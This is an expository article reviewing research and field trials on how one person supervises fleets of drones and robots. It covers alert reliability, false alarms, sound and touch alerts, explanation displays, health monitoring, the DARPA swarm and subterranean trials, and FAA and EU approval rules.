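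In two experiments reported in *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control*, Dixon and Wickens had pilots fly a simulated drone between waypoints, search for targets and monitor gauges, with a sound to warn of failures. According to *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006), more missed failures reduced only reliance (trusting that silence meant no failure), while more false alarms appeared to reduce both reliance and compliance (responding when the alert sounded). The evidence for the effect of false alarms was weak because the experiments did not measure the pilots' other work precisely enough.

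### What pilots did with a bad alert

In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) repeated part of the work with an eye tracker. Thirty-nine student pilots each flew one simulated drone. They had to fly to targets and report on them, spot small camouflaged objects on the way, and report ten system failures, each lasting 30 seconds.

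One group had no alert and another had a perfect alert. The third group's alert gave three false alarms and missed one failure, while the fourth group's gave one false alarm and missed three failures. The pilots knew which kind of error to expect but not how often it would occur.

| | No alert | Perfect alert | Mostly false alarms | Mostly misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures detected when busy | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
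| Time to respond when busy | 11.5 s | 4.8 s | 23.3 s | 14.8 s |
| Time before first look at the gauges when busy | 19 s | 4.5 s | 16 s | 4 s |
| Share of quiet time spent looking at the gauges | 13% | 6% | 11% | 19% |
| Camouflaged objects found in quiet periods | 89% | 82% | 75% | 61% |

In quiet periods every group detected all the failures, and an alert of any kind made responses faster. But when failures occurred while pilots were inspecting a target, those who had frequent false alarms reported only 42% of them. The alert sounded for nine out of ten of the failures, but these pilots had stopped complying with it.

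Pilots whose alert often missed failures still looked at the gauges as soon as it sounded, so their compliance was intact. But they relied on it less, so in quiet periods they spent more time looking at the gauges than pilots with no alert at all and seemed to find fewer camouflaged objects, though the second difference was only marginally significant. This extra checking did not help them catch failures when they were busy. Perhaps they went back to waiting for the alert once they had a target to inspect, but the published figures for time spent looking at the gauges cover only the quiet periods, so they can't confirm this.

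Wickens and colleagues also estimate that pilots with frequent false alarms spent about seven extra seconds checking the gauges before they responded. That estimate is shaky. In the group with no alert, pilots first looked at the gauges after 19 seconds on average, but responded after 11.5. Since pilots can't respond to a gauge before looking at it, the two averages must cover different sets of failures, and subtracting one from the other is risky.

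An unreliable alert would probably cause two problems for a supervisor of twenty drones. False alarms about drone 7 would delay the response to its next real fault. Missed faults would make the supervisor keep checking drone 7, which takes time from the other nineteen. These pilots each had only one drone, but Dixon and colleagues report that Levinthal and Wickens found similar effects in a simulation with several.

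### Why false alarms did more harm

Dixon and colleagues then ran a stricter test without a drone. Thirty-two students kept a drifting target centred with a joystick and watched a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They did 80 trials of 30 seconds each, and the gauge left its safe range in half of them.

For one group, the alert sounded in all 40 trials with a failure and also in 32 of the 40 without one. Silence therefore always meant that the gauge was normal, so these students had no reason to check it until the alert sounded. But the false alarms reduced their reliance on silence as well as their compliance with alerts. Even before any alert or failure in a trial, their average joystick tracking error was 243, compared with no more than 131 for students with a perfect alert or no alert.

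For another group, the alert gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. These students responded to true alarms as quickly as people with a perfect alert, so the misses reduced only reliance.

The students who received false alarms also accepted 35% of them as real, even though they double-checked the alerts, which made them slower.

Dixon and colleagues suggest that people notice false alarms more than misses and may start to see the whole system as unreliable. The number of interruptions could be another reason, since the group with false alarms heard 72 alarms and the group with misses heard eight. The experiment had about eight students in each group and an alert that was wrong 40% of the time, so it is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size in a working fleet.

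### Is 70% reliable good enough?

An alert that is wrong often enough does more harm than good. Wickens and colleagues put the minimum useful reliability at about 70%, based on a review of earlier experiments by Wickens and Dixon. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* puts it at about 75% and adds that people may keep depending on a less reliable alert even when they would do better to ignore it.

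Neither figure is a safe target for a designer, because "reliability" depends on what one counts. In the drone experiment, the poor alerts made four errors for every ten failures, which Wickens and colleagues call 60% reliable. That figure leaves out the time when the alerts were correctly silent. If the flight had lasted an hour and the software had checked the gauges every second, the same four errors would make the alerts 99.9% reliable. Dixon and colleagues also call their alerts 60% reliable, but they included correct silences in the 48 of 80 trials where the alert was right. Programs that warn air traffic controllers of conflicts can also look very accurate or very inaccurate, depending on the method of analysis.

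Faults were also far more common in these experiments than in ordinary flying. Suppose that one check in 1,000 coincides with a real fault, and that the alert detects 99% of faults and sounds falsely in 1% of healthy checks. In 1,000 checks we would expect

- 1 × 0.99 = 0.99 true alarms, and
- 999 × 0.01 = 9.99 false alarms.

About 9% of the alarms are real (0.99 / (0.99 + 9.99)). This alert is right in 99% of checks, well above either limit, but ten out of eleven alarms are false. In the 2005 experiment, about three-quarters of the alarms from the false-alarm-prone alert were real, and busy pilots still reported fewer than half the failures.

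A better detection rate hardly helps, because even if the alert caught every fault, only 9.1% of its alarms would be real. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise that share to 50%. The designer could also require two alarms in a row. If errors are independent from one check to the next, this raises the share to 91%, and the alert still catches 98% of lasting faults, one check later. But errors often persist, as when a badly calibrated sensor gives the same false reading twice.

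A low share of real alarms can be acceptable if checking is quick and the danger is great. If each alarm takes ten seconds to check, the supervisor spends just under two minutes on alarms for each real fault. That is worth the time for a drone heading towards a crowded beach, but probably not for a slightly dirty lens. The number of false alarms also grows with the fleet, so a designer might put minor faults on a list instead of sounding an alarm.

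### Sounds, a vest and a wristband

Most alerts give the supervisor one more thing to look at, so researchers at MIT tested alerts that used sound and touch. In their simulation, one person supervised four armed drones, corrected any that drifted off course or fell behind schedule, and listened to radio chatter for a code word. Two experiments each compared a threshold alert, which gave one short signal, with a continuous alert, which kept the person informed of the drone's state.

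Donmez and colleagues include the earlier sound experiment, by Graham and Cummings (2007), as an appendix. The results come from 39 military personnel, who each supervised one drone in one session and four in another. Some heard a continuous sound that changed as a drone drifted further off course, and they corrected course errors faster than those who heard a single beep.

The continuous course sound also slowed people's responses to late arrivals that were signalled only by a beep. Graham and Cummings think it masked the beep, which lasted about 18 milliseconds. It did not slow responses when late arrivals had their own continuous sound, because that sound played until the person acted. Afterwards, 16 participants asked for something more than a simple beep.

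A fleet designer should therefore test alerts together, since an alert that works well alone may be inaudible when another is playing. The sessions also lasted only 30 minutes, and many participants, including Air Force pilots, did not want to hear continuous noise for hours every day.

The touch experiment was a pilot study with usable data from 12 people, mostly members of the researchers' laboratory. A wristband vibrated for course errors, and a vest inflated when a drone was going to be late. People corrected course errors about 2.5 seconds sooner with continuous vibration than with a single vibration. Part of that gain may come from an earlier warning, because the continuous vibration began to strengthen well before the 10-degree limit that triggered the single one. Most participants still preferred the single vibration, and some wrongly believed the continuous version had slowed them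 down.

For late arrivals, Donmez and colleagues report the opposite result, with responses 1.7 seconds faster when the vest inflated briefly than when it stayed inflated. But they had removed five responses of 34 to 42 seconds, four of which came from the brief version. Including them would erase nearly all of the advantage, or reverse it. Some of the delays seem to have happened because the vest inflated late or not at all. That is a good reason to exclude them when comparing two kinds of signal, but a faulty vest could also delay a supervisor at work.

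Neither experiment tested people without sound or touch signals, so we can't tell from them how much such signals help. People did come to rely on the signals, though. Some participants in the touch study looked at the screen only after feeling a vibration. This is efficient if the alerts are perfect, but a drone whose fault triggers no vibration could go unnoticed for a long time.

As described, the sounds and vibrations did not identify the drone either, so the person still had to find the right one of the four on the screen. Shillig, Tschurtschenthaler and Schulte (2025) measured this kind of search in *Experimental Evaluation of Pilot Visual Response to Understand Situational Awareness* by timing how long a pilot's gaze took to reach a vehicle after a question about its location. The same measure could show whether "drone 7" in a message is enough, or whether the icon should also flash.

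### Pointing at the wrong problem

An alert can be correct and still lead people to work on something unimportant. In *The Impact of Intelligent Aiding for Multiple Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Schedule Management*, Cummings, Brzezinski and Lee used the same MIT simulation to test software that predicted when two or more of four drones would need the operator at once. The software highlighted those periods by fading the rest of the timeline and recommended which target to delay.

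Twelve people with drone, military or piloting experience tried several versions. When plans changed often, people with the warnings scored worse than people with a plain timeline. Those with the warnings kept asking for delays to prevent clashes that might never happen, and overlooked drones that were about to be late. Clashes were much easier to see on the screen, even though a clash only made a drone more likely to miss its target, while a late drone was certain to miss.

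In a redesign, triangles appeared on a small rectangle next to a drone's timeline when the drone was due to be late or to clash with another. The person could also preview how a delay would affect either that drone alone or all four drones, depending on the version. Among 15 new participants, those with the single-drone preview did best. The four-drone preview was no better than having no triangles, although it contained more information. People using it switched the preview on and off about twice as often, apparently because they found it hard to interpret.

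The experiment was small and concerned schedules rather than failures, but it supports limiting a message to one vehicle and the decision at hand. This limit can also hide effects on other vehicles. For example, a supervisor who sees only drone 7's schedule won't see that delaying drone 7 leaves drone 12 without a radio relay.

### Explaining what a drone is doing

Once an alert draws attention to drone 7, the supervisor needs to know whether the drone's behaviour makes sense. Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory divide transparency into three levels, based on Endsley's levels of situation awareness.

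| Level | What the supervisor learns | Example for drone 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What the vehicle is doing and trying to achieve | Returning to base |
| 2 | Why | The battery is at 28% and the headwind is strong |
| 3 | What it expects to happen, and how uncertain that is | It will probably land with 5% left |

Mercado and colleagues (2016) tested these levels on people who planned missions for several unmanned vehicles. For each mission, software recommended a first and second choice of plan, and its first choice was wrong in three out of eight missions. People chose the right plan more often when the screen showed more levels. They took no longer to decide, and their workload did not rise.

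Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021) had less success with detailed explanations in *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*. Their search-and-rescue screen followed four drones that changed their behaviour without human approval, for example by flying lower and slower in mist or by tracking a person. In an early version, a box opened for each event to explain why the drone had acted and how its flight had changed. When 26 students reviewed recordings of this version, 83% could not understand or check all the events that happened at once.

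The redesigned screen showed a short label beside the drone, such as "mist detected, flying lower", and opened the detailed box only when the drone's confidence was low. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang then showed people five 90-second recordings. Each of 78 online volunteers watched one, and seven people with drone experience watched all five. When two events happened together, 64% of the volunteers who had only short labels understood both, compared with 48% of those who also had detailed boxes. Each recording had about 16 volunteers, so the gap was two or three people and could easily be chance. Rated workload was almost the same with and without the boxes.

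Information overload is still a plausible explanation, because participants most often complained that things happened too fast. Only a quarter of the participants with the detailed boxes noticed that a drone had changed mode from searching to tracking.

The two studies may not conflict. People in the planning study compared two plans for one mission, and the extra information was directly relevant to that choice. The volunteers watching four drones had no choice to make and little time to read. A supervisor could therefore get a short label for every event, and read the reasons behind one drone's events when deciding what to do about that drone.

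### Explanations of things that did not happen

In some of the recordings, the drone was wrong. In one, it mistook an object for a person and began to track it. Volunteers answered 23% of the questions about that mission correctly, compared with 62.5% for a mission in which a drone correctly recognised mist. Five of the seven experienced people also believed a person was there.

Agrawal and Cleland-Huang conclude that explanations worsened automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's judgment without question. Their experiment can't establish this because every recording included an explanation, and people might have believed the drone just as readily without one. Many also had trouble seeing what was in the video. Ten of the 15 complaints came from the recording with the imaginary person, so some viewers may have trusted the drone because they could not tell for themselves what the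 video showed.

The rule for opening the detailed box also gives the supervisor the least evidence when a drone is wrong but has high confidence. In one recording, a drone reported nonexistent mist with high confidence, so the screen showed only the short label. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang recommend also considering the consequences of an action, which would at least open the box for a dangerous mistake.

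Checking every explanation against the video is only a partial solution. Over 80% of volunteers looked at the video, or wanted to, when there was one event, but only about 20% looked at both videos when there were two.

The clearest success was an alert about a drone whose command to return home had failed. A blinking icon indicated that the drone needed manual control to prevent a crash. Six of the seven experienced people noticed and said they would have taken over, although they were watching a recording and could not do so. The message had identified the drone, the problem and the action needed.

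A language model could summarize the readings from twenty drones in a few sentences and answer questions about any one drone. This might shorten the search for the cause of a fault, but the model would depend on the same readings. If the camera software mistakes a log for a person, a well-written sentence about the person makes the mistake more convincing. A fair test of such summaries would have to include faults the model leaves out and events it describes wrongly, and measure how often supervisors notice.

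### When the alarm stays silent

An alert can't reveal a fault that corrupts the data the alert relies on, such as a false satellite signal that makes a stray drone appear to be on its route. When there is no alert, the drone may be healthy, but the detector may also have failed or the radio link may be dead.

Good alerts can make the failure of a single vehicle harder to notice. Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, compares automation, which helps while it is correct but hurts when it fails, to a tree that falls harder the taller it has grown. A supervisor whose alarm has been right for a year has good reason to stop checking drones that seem healthy, and will then be slow to find a fault the alarm misses.

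A heartbeat signal lets the ground station detect a dead link. Each drone sends a short message at regular intervals, and the station raises an alert when several in a row fail to arrive. Suppose twenty drones each send one heartbeat a second and the radio loses 5% of them at random. An alert after three missing heartbeats would give a false alarm about once every seven minutes across the fleet. An alert after five would give one about once every two days and take only two seconds longer to detect a dead link. Real radio losses tend to come in bursts, for instance when a drone flies behind a building, so false alarms would be more frequent in practice.

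A heartbeat shows only that the radio and the program sending the signal still work. A drone with a frozen camera can keep sending normal heartbeats. The signal is more useful if it includes a measure of the job itself, such as the number of new pictures since the last heartbeat.

Neighbouring vehicles can check a drone's position without relying on its own estimate. Suppose drones 7 and 8 report positions 50 metres apart, but a radio measurement between them gives 80. One of the reported positions is wrong, but this measurement alone doesn't show which. If the measured distances from drone 9 also conflict with drone 7's reported position but match drone 8's, the fault is probably in drone 7. The check fails when all three positions have the same error. If a false satellite signal moves every reported position 30 metres east, the distances between them still match the radio measurements.

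The supervisor can also inspect one vehicle at a time on a schedule, whether or not anything seems wrong. If the supervisor looks at one of twenty drones for five seconds every 30 seconds, inspection takes a sixth of the supervisor's time, and each drone is inspected every ten minutes. If a fault starts at a random moment, the next look at that drone comes five minutes later on average. If each look has an 80% chance of revealing the fault, the average time to detection is seven and a half minutes. That is too slow for a drone heading for a beach, but fast enough to catch a frozen camera before the end of an hour's search.

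Software can make the schedule more efficient by skipping drones that the supervisor has just looked at. The newer ground station that Lim and colleagues tested already adjusted its help based on the operator's gaze and the state of the drones and the mission. They tested the system as a whole, so the result doesn't show how much the gaze tracking contributed. Crandall, Cummings and colleagues (2011) analyse ways for a computer to guide an operator's attention among several robots. This is close to scheduled inspection, although a fixed schedule would also include robots that the computer classifies as healthy.

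The experiments described here tested threshold alerts, continuous signals and explanations on people, but not heartbeats or checks by neighbouring vehicles. Engineers can test without a supervisor whether those two methods detect a fault, but both still end in an alert, which people may ignore for the same reasons as any other. Scheduled inspection depends even more on the person. A useful test would be to have supervisors inspect healthy drones for several hours, then freeze one drone's camera and count how many supervisors notice.

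## Field trials and flight approvals

Robots in field trials fail without anyone staging the failures. Sensors break, radio links drop out behind buildings, and drones fly into obstacles. A few trials have put one person in charge of a real fleet under these conditions, although other people were often watching the robots too.

### One operator, 174 robots and a health engineer

Between 2018 and 2021, the US military research agency DARPA held exercises in which robot swarms searched mock towns, as part of a programme called OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics). The last exercise took place in November 2021 at Fort Campbell, in a training town about 300 metres across with some 45 buildings. Printed markers stood for people, bombs and information, and some of the mock bombs and enemies could put a robot out of action by radio.

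*From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023) describes the swarm that Northrop Grumman brought to the event. By the end, the team had 174 robots in use at once, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground, and one operator commanded them by sketching on a laptop map. In one run, the operator sent out every available robot with nine orders. The fan-out formula applies when an operator attends to each robot separately, so it does not fit this way of working.

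The operator did not have to watch each robot's health. Over several exercises the team had settled on five roles, each with about as much responsibility as one person could handle.

| Role | People | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Swarm commander | 1 | Made the plan and followed the mission |
| Swarm operator | 1 | Turned the plan into orders |
| Swarm health engineer | 1 | Monitored the radio network and individual robots |
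| Field operations officer | 1 | Managed launches, recovery, repairs and safety |
| Field support | 8 or 9 | Placed and recovered robots, and acted as safety spotters |

An engineer from the radio supplier brings the total to 13 or 14 people, which is about 13 robots per person. Much of their work was carrying and repairing robots, and Taranta and colleagues expect better technology to reduce the need for it. But a lone fleet supervisor would have to do the health engineer's job as well as everything else. The operator could ask the engineer to investigate an error or take command of a single robot.

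The engineer's job resembled that of Porat's operators, but with 174 robots instead of 15 to 17. At five seconds per robot, one round of checks would take 14.5 minutes, so the engineer needed the screen to show which robots to check first.

The screen listed all the robots and showed an icon for each on the map. Both used the same colours: green for idle, blue for a robot with a task, red for one that someone had disabled, and orange for "killed" or "unknown". A robot became "unknown" after seven seconds without a heartbeat signal. "Killed" presumably meant that a mock bomb or enemy had put the robot out of action.

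Orange is a poor label by Degani and Heymann's test because it covers two states that call for different responses. It can mean that a robot has lost its link and may have crashed, or that the robot has been "killed" in the game but still works. Blue has a similar weakness, since a robot with a task can be stuck. The engineer could open a window showing the condition of each component, or check the robot's video and logs, but first needed a reason to choose that robot.

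The commander also had a coverage map, which showed unseen ground in dark brown and recently seen ground in full colour. The colour faded to magenta over 20 minutes as the information went out of date. The software used each robot's movements and a three-dimensional model of the town to calculate what its camera could see. The map would therefore still show ground as seen if a robot passed it with a frozen camera, and would mark the wrong ground if a robot's position estimate was wrong.

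Most task failures at Fort Campbell happened because robots could not work out exactly where they were or find their way. The ground robots were not precise enough to enter buildings by themselves, so the team took part mainly in the first phase of the mission, the search. When a robot failed at a task, another had to take over or the commander had to rethink the plan.

Taranta and colleagues mention broken sensors, malfunctions and occasional collisions, but their results do not include a count of failed robots. The figure of 174 is the number of robots in use at once, not the number that finished their work. The commander started each mission when enough of the swarm was running. This is sensible for interchangeable search robots but would be dangerous for a light show over a crowd.

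Safety spotters also stood around the town during the missions and could see a robot hit a wall whether or not its icon changed colour. The trial is good evidence that one person can give orders to 174 robots, but much weaker evidence that the same person could have kept track of which ones had failed.

### A commander in a headset

*Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (Brown and Adams, 2023) reports that the other OFFSET team, led by Raytheon BBN, had planned to bring 250 robots but had only 183. One commander directed the swarm through a virtual-reality headset, without a direct view of the robots or the town.

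The interface showed information about both groups and individual robots. The commander mostly worked with groups of robots that shared a task, but a drone's icon also had bars for its battery and radio connection and symbols for its equipment and current task. A sound played when a mock enemy or bomb put a robot out of action, and a synthetic voice announced failed tasks, for example "Surveil failed".

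That message identifies the kind of task but not the building or the drone. The software sent five drones to survey each building, four for the sides and one for the roof, and the plan often started many surveys at once. With eight surveys under way, the commander would have 40 drones to consider. Other parts of the display may have narrowed the search, but a message such as "Survey of building 12 failed, drone 7 blocked" would have made the search unnecessary.

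A task could fail without any fault in the drone. Brown and Adams studied congestion, in which robots block one another's paths. A blocked drone hovers while it looks for another route, and hovering uses more power than flying to a destination. These drones could fly for only 10 to 20 minutes on a battery, so a few minutes of waiting used a large share of it. The drone's icon could still show a healthy link and the right task, so the commander would have to notice that the icon was not moving to spot the problem.

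Lost radio contact was also hard to interpret. Each robot needed a clear line of sight to a base station, which buildings and trees regularly blocked, so a silent robot might be broken or just behind a house. Northrop Grumman's robots could relay messages through their neighbours, which made losing contact less likely. A designer who wants an alert for every lost link should therefore choose the radio network first, because on a network with frequent gaps most of those alerts would be false.

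Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) answer "Yes!" to the question in their title, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* They studied the team's two trained commanders during the final exercise. An algorithm estimated each commander's workload from measurements of thinking, speech, hearing and physical effort. Only 3.2% of 12,181 estimates counted as overload. According to Oregon State University, the commanders also rated their own workload, stress and fatigue every ten minutes during the exercises.

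The 3.2% is encouraging, but it is an average over time. In a three-hour shift, it would mean about six minutes of overload, which might do little harm if spread out but could do a lot if it came all at once while several robots were failing. Adams and colleagues also write that the commanders crossed the overload threshold frequently. The visual part of the workload came from a model, not from measurements, although the commanders worked mostly by looking at a virtual world.

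More importantly, workload does not measure awareness, because a commander who has not noticed a broken robot may feel less busy than one who is trying to fix it. The commanders completed their missions, often in difficult conditions, but a swarm can complete a mission with several robots missing. Adams and her co-authors belonged to the organisations that built the system, so an independent test with newly trained commanders would be valuable.

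### Sixteen search missions

In DARPA's Subterranean Challenge, teams of robots searched tunnels, caves and underground rooms for objects such as backpacks, ropes and dummies representing survivors. Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*, used one of the top teams to measure how much a human operator adds.

They first reviewed the records of four one-hour runs in Australian caves. The robots and operators found 16 of 44 objects. The operators drove robots by hand for less than nine minutes in the four hours, mostly to send them to new areas. This suggested that the robots might manage alone.

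Robinson and colleagues then ran twelve half-hour missions on an outdoor course in Brisbane, each with 16 hidden objects and three or four ground robots. The two operators had each done about 100 earlier runs. In half of the missions, the operator could redirect or drive the robots at any time. In the other half, the robots chose their own routes and the operator only confirmed the objects they reported. The table pairs the missions by course and operator and counts a robot as lost if it had a safety-related event such as a fall.

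| Course and operator | Found with operator in control | Robots lost | Found by robots alone | Robots lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Course 1, first operator | 15 | 0 | 15 | 2 |
| Course 1, second operator | 16 | 1 | 13 | 0 |
| Course 2, first operator | 14 | 0 | 7 | 1 |
| Course 2, second operator | 14 | 1 | 14 | 0 |
| Course 3, first operator | 15 | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| Course 3, second operator | 16 | 0 | 16 | 0 |

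With an operator in control, the teams found 90 of 96 objects. Robinson and colleagues give a total of 81 for the robots alone, but the results of the individual missions add up to 79. The difference is probably the two objects in one mission that the robots found or reported too late to count.

Most of the operators' advantage came from a single mission. On the second course, an added obstacle left a narrow gap, and the robots got stuck where they could cover little new ground and found only seven objects. With the same operator in control, they had got past this point and found 14. Without that pair of missions, the totals out of 80 are 76 with an operator and 72 without. The operators therefore helped mainly when the robots got stuck.

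The first row is a real case of a good mission result hiding failed vehicles. One robot got caught on equipment and another fell over, leaving only one of the three working. The team still found 15 objects, as many as the team that lost no robots, so someone who saw only the final score would have no reason to suspect that two robots were down. The losses may have slowed the team, since its robots detected the fifteenth object after about 27 minutes, compared with 18 and a half for the other team, but the missing operator could also explain that delay.

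Operators who controlled the robots took longer to deal with their reports. On average they looked at a report 1 minute 43 seconds after the detection, compared with 1 minute 8 seconds when the robots worked alone. They then took another 1 minute 41 seconds to submit it, compared with 31 seconds. Managing the robots probably took time away from the reports, and the operators rated this work as significantly more demanding. However, every operator first did the mission in which they controlled the robots, then watched the robots search the same course on their own. They had already seen many of the objects by the second mission, which would also have made its reports quicker to confirm.

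### What the operators could not tell from the robots' behaviour

The operators came to trust the robots more after watching them work alone, but could not always understand what the robots were doing, even in missions that went well. In one mission, an operator thought the robots had chosen paths that would leave them too little time, but "they very quickly did that coverage and surprised me". The operator could see where the robots were going but wrongly predicted the result, a failure of what Endsley calls projection. A line such as "remaining area: 6 minutes" might have prevented it.

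An operator who steps in because of a wrong prediction can damage the robots. One operator recalled an earlier cave run in which the operators distrusted the robots' choices and took over, and the robots rolled over and broke. After the Brisbane missions, one operator's lesson was to "just leave them be, unless there's a clear-cut reason why you should intervene".

That advice is reasonable if trouble is easy to see. One operator said it "should be pretty obvious" when a robot was doing something harmful. That may be true of a robot lying on its side, but people in the experiments on weak motors and moved icons often missed changes in plain view.

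In Brisbane, a safety observer followed each robot and could press an emergency stop if the robot was about to damage itself, a person or property. One operator with three or four robots therefore had three or four observers. They all had radios for sharing information about hazards, so the operator could learn of a problem from the observer beside the robot and did not have to find every problem alone.

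The five safety-related events were all physical mishaps:

- A robot got caught on equipment, and another fell over in the same mission, although nobody pressed the stop for the fall.
- An observer stopped a robot that was trying to climb a steep ramp, before it could fall.
- A robot pulled on temporary fencing.
- A robot fell into a ditch.

In another case, a robot entered an area that the staff had meant to close off. They stopped the robot, fixed the mistake in the course and let it continue. They did not count this as a safety event.

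Two of the five events happened with an operator in control and three without. Robinson and colleagues calculate 34% fewer events per minute of robot time with an operator, but one more or one fewer event would change that figure greatly. Because observers were present, we also can't know how the operators would have done alone. On the ramp, the observer acted before the robot fell, so the operator had no fall to notice. A company that removes the observers after such a trial would be relying on a screen that nobody has tested without them.

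One kind of aggregation did improve the screen. The robots' object detectors gave many false alarms because a stricter setting would have missed real objects. At the Subterranean Challenge final, the team's software tracked each object's location so that it could send the operator fewer reports without making the detectors less sensitive. Merging ten sightings of one backpack does not hide a failed robot, as long as the robot's health reports stay separate.

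### The FAA's study of one person and many drones

US regulations forbid one person to operate several drones at once without special permission. To prepare for a change to this rule, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) paid for a study by ASSURE, a group of universities that does drone research for the agency. *Establish Pilot Proficiency Requirements* (2022), the resulting report, is advice to the FAA and not its policy. Julie Adams, who studied the swarm commanders, co-wrote it.

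The researchers reviewed about 100 papers and found no field studies of the kinds of missions companies want to fly. Most of the papers described simulations, and very few measured safety outcomes such as collisions or lost drones. Many relied on people's own reports of their workload and awareness.

ASSURE then analysed two jobs in detail. In one, a person supervises up to 100 delivery drones that work independently. In the other, a person supervises up to 11 drones that work together to start controlled fires along a ridge. ASSURE identified nine kinds of remedy that the FAA could require, including better displays, training, decision aids and more capable drones. All nine might help with each of the six classes of hazard, so ASSURE could not use the analysis to recommend one over another.

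The researchers found 78 possible causes of a bad decision by the supervisor, 18 of which involved automation. Four of these were hardware or software failures, which call for repair or replacement, so a regulator who asked only for a better display would not address them. The other 14 concerned how far people trust or understand the automation, and for these the researchers suggest training or a decision aid that makes its reasoning clearer.

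The researchers also built a computer model of a delivery supervisor's workload and ran 8,875 simulated trials of normal operations. Most effects were small or absent, but the largest often came from the number of drones and the number launched together. The available studies had too little data on fleets of more than 10 to 15 drones, so the researchers had to assume how workload grows beyond that. The model also did not assume a particular screen. It can suggest how busy a supervisor of 100 drones might be, but not whether that supervisor would notice that one had failed.

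ASSURE had planned to follow the model with a simulation that used real people. In September 2021 the project dropped the simulation and expanded the modelling instead.

### Four drones per pilot

In September 2025 the FAA allowed the Las Vegas police to have one pilot oversee up to four drones at once. The New York Power Authority received a similar approval in January 2026. The FAA has since created a simpler application process for public safety agencies, and twelve more have received approval, including the New York and San Francisco police. These details come from Skydio's *The BVLOS revolution continues*, a sponsored article by the company that makes the drones. (BVLOS means "beyond visual line of sight".)

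According to Skydio, applicants have to explain how a pilot can supervise several aircraft without making flights less safe. The company's answer is mostly automation, supported by a screen with three main features:

- a map with every drone, nearby aircraft and geofences
- a separate view of each flying drone, with live video, flight readings, controls and alerts
- buttons that make all the drones pause, descend or return to land

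This is much closer to a display of individual vehicles than to mission-level status. With only four drones, a designer can give each one its own video and readings, which would be impossible with 174. But the article gives no measurements of how quickly pilots notice an alert, and a pilot following a suspect through one drone's camera may not be looking at the other three views.

The fleet-wide buttons could help pilots handle simultaneous conflicts, which slowed them in the NASA simulation. If a helicopter approaches, one click makes every drone descend. A button that always applies to all drones also prevents the selection mistake made in Melbourne. But descending may be unsafe for a drone just above a roof, so the pilot still needs to know where each drone is.

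The warning about the helicopter has a gap too, because the drones would not detect an aircraft this way unless it broadcast its position. Many aircraft do, and Skydio says picking up their signals helps pilots stay clear of low-flying "cooperative" aircraft. The approvals reduce the risk by keeping drones low, typically within 200 feet of the ground or 50 feet of a structure, where crewed aircraft seldom fly.

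If a drone's battery runs low or it loses its connection, it returns by itself, and Skydio says this doesn't add to the pilot's workload. But the pilot still has to know about it. Suppose a drone watching the back door of a house turns for home while the pilot is dealing with another call. The drone is safe, but nobody is watching the door. An alert such as "Drone 2 returning, back door unwatched" would add a few seconds of work, but it would tell the pilot about the gap when the pilot needs to know.

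### Rules for routine flights

Special permissions work better for a few police forces than for a whole industry. In August 2025 the FAA proposed Part 108, rules for routine flights beyond visual line of sight. Under the proposal, a "flight coordinator" would oversee largely automated flights instead of steering each drone by hand, which is close to the role of a fleet supervisor.

In the European Union, an operator who wants to fly drones beyond visual line of sight normally has to assess the risks and get authorisation from a national aviation authority. One objective in the usual method, the Specific Operations Risk Assessment, is that a human-factors evaluation has found the interface suitable for the mission. This evaluation can reveal that a display hides the failure of one drone, but only if the evaluators make a drone fail while the supervisor is busy with the others.
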